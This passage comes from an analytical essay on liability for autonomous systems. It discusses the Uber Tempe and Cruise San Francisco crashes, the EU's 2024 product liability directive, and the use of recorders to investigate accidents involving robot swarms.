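The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving. They relied on the operator to handle such emergencies,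 although Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It said Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against inattention, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

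A prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She partly fits Elish's description, since Uber had designed a system that depended on a bored person staying alert. But the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so both she and Uber were at fault.

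The crash does not support the argument for a responsibility gap either. Investigators could trace the death to decisions people had made, such as the one-second pause, and several of these decisions could have been criticized before the crash.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise's driverless cars had state permits to carry passengers when one of them seriously injured a pedestrian on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck her first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to Cruise's later recall notice, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

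The Cruise car caused the second injury while pulling over, which is normally a safe response to a minor collision. It had no operator inside to blame. Cruise treated the fault as one of design and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

Much of the official action concerned what Cruise had told the authorities. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging. In 2024, it agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

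The permits didn't protect Cruise from any of this, and they gave the authorities something to suspend. Prior approval has that advantage whether or not the approval was right. The penalties show that authorities can hold a company responsible for its conduct after an accident even when blame for the accident itself is unclear.

### The new European liability rules

For products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the older European liability rules. It closes much of the gap in makers' liability by counting software as a product, however the maker supplies it. Liability still doesn't depend on fault.

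A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within its control. If the carts' maker still controls their learning software, it will struggle to defend itself by arguing that the row in the lobby came from something the carts learned after sale.

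The court must take the relevant safety requirements into account, but meeting them isn't a defence in itself. Compliance frees the maker from liability only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one probably won't qualify for this exemption. If the maker breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

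The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the maker rebuts it. This last rule seems well suited to learning swarms, although courts have yet to decide what counts as "excessively difficult".

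The maker can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has excluded this defence. The relevant knowledge is what was available to anyone, including while the maker kept control of the product, so this maker's own failure to foresee the defect isn't enough.

The Directive doesn't normally make the hospital liable, because it covers makers, importers and others in the supply chain, as well as anyone who substantially modifies a product. Burton and colleagues considered this kind of solution incomplete. The visitor has a better chance of compensation, but the hospital may still reduce its liability by replacing porters with carts. Claims against the hospital depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in February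 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Recording what a robot did

Every way of assigning responsibility depends on knowing what happened. The NTSB could reconstruct the last 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash because the car had recorded its sensor data and classifications. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that all robots carry a similar recorder, which they called an "ethical black box" after flight recorders.

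For a swarm, Winfield and colleagues want records of each robot's battery, sensor readings, movements and behaviour, the positions of all the robots, and every human intervention. Investigators would combine these with witness statements to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. An independent team appointed by the governance board would investigate, and the operators would have to implement its recommendations before restarting the swarm. Winfield and colleagues also want near misses to be investigated, a practice that has greatly improved safety in aviation.

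The hospital might find from the logs that the carts in the lobby had been forming shorter rows for weeks. This would change the moral question, because the hospital couldn't easily claim that the accident was unforeseeable if it could have seen the pattern in its own data. A hospital that uses a good recorder therefore also has a duty to review the recordings.

The Machinery Regulation's one-year minimum for keeping safety data may be too short. Under the liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The maker could therefore lawfully delete the most useful evidence before the injured person sues.

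Swarms make an investigation harder. Investigators have to combine the logs of ten carts, whose clocks may disagree. If two clocks differ by half a second, a cart moving at 0.8 metres per second appears 40 centimetres from where it was, which may be enough to change the apparent order of events. Investigators also need the version of each cart's learned behaviour from the time of the accident, because the carts keep learning afterwards.

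It may also be impossible to identify the robot that caused the harm. Suppose four carts stand side by side across the corridor and delay a patient's bed. Removing any one cart would have left a gap too narrow for the bed. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular contribution, and here it would have happened even if any one cart had been absent. This matters mainly when the carts belong to different owners, because a hospital that owned all four could answer for the group. Winfield and colleagues imagine a swarm of courier robots, rate confusion about who owns and operates them as a medium risk, and propose marking each robot with its owner and contact details.

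According to an article published in January 2025, nobody had yet done any work specifically on investigating swarm accidents. The article suggests starting from methods for social robots, which interact with people one at a time. If ten robot carts formed a row and caused an accident, for example, those methods could reconstruct what each cart did, but investigators would still need a way to explain why the carts formed the row.
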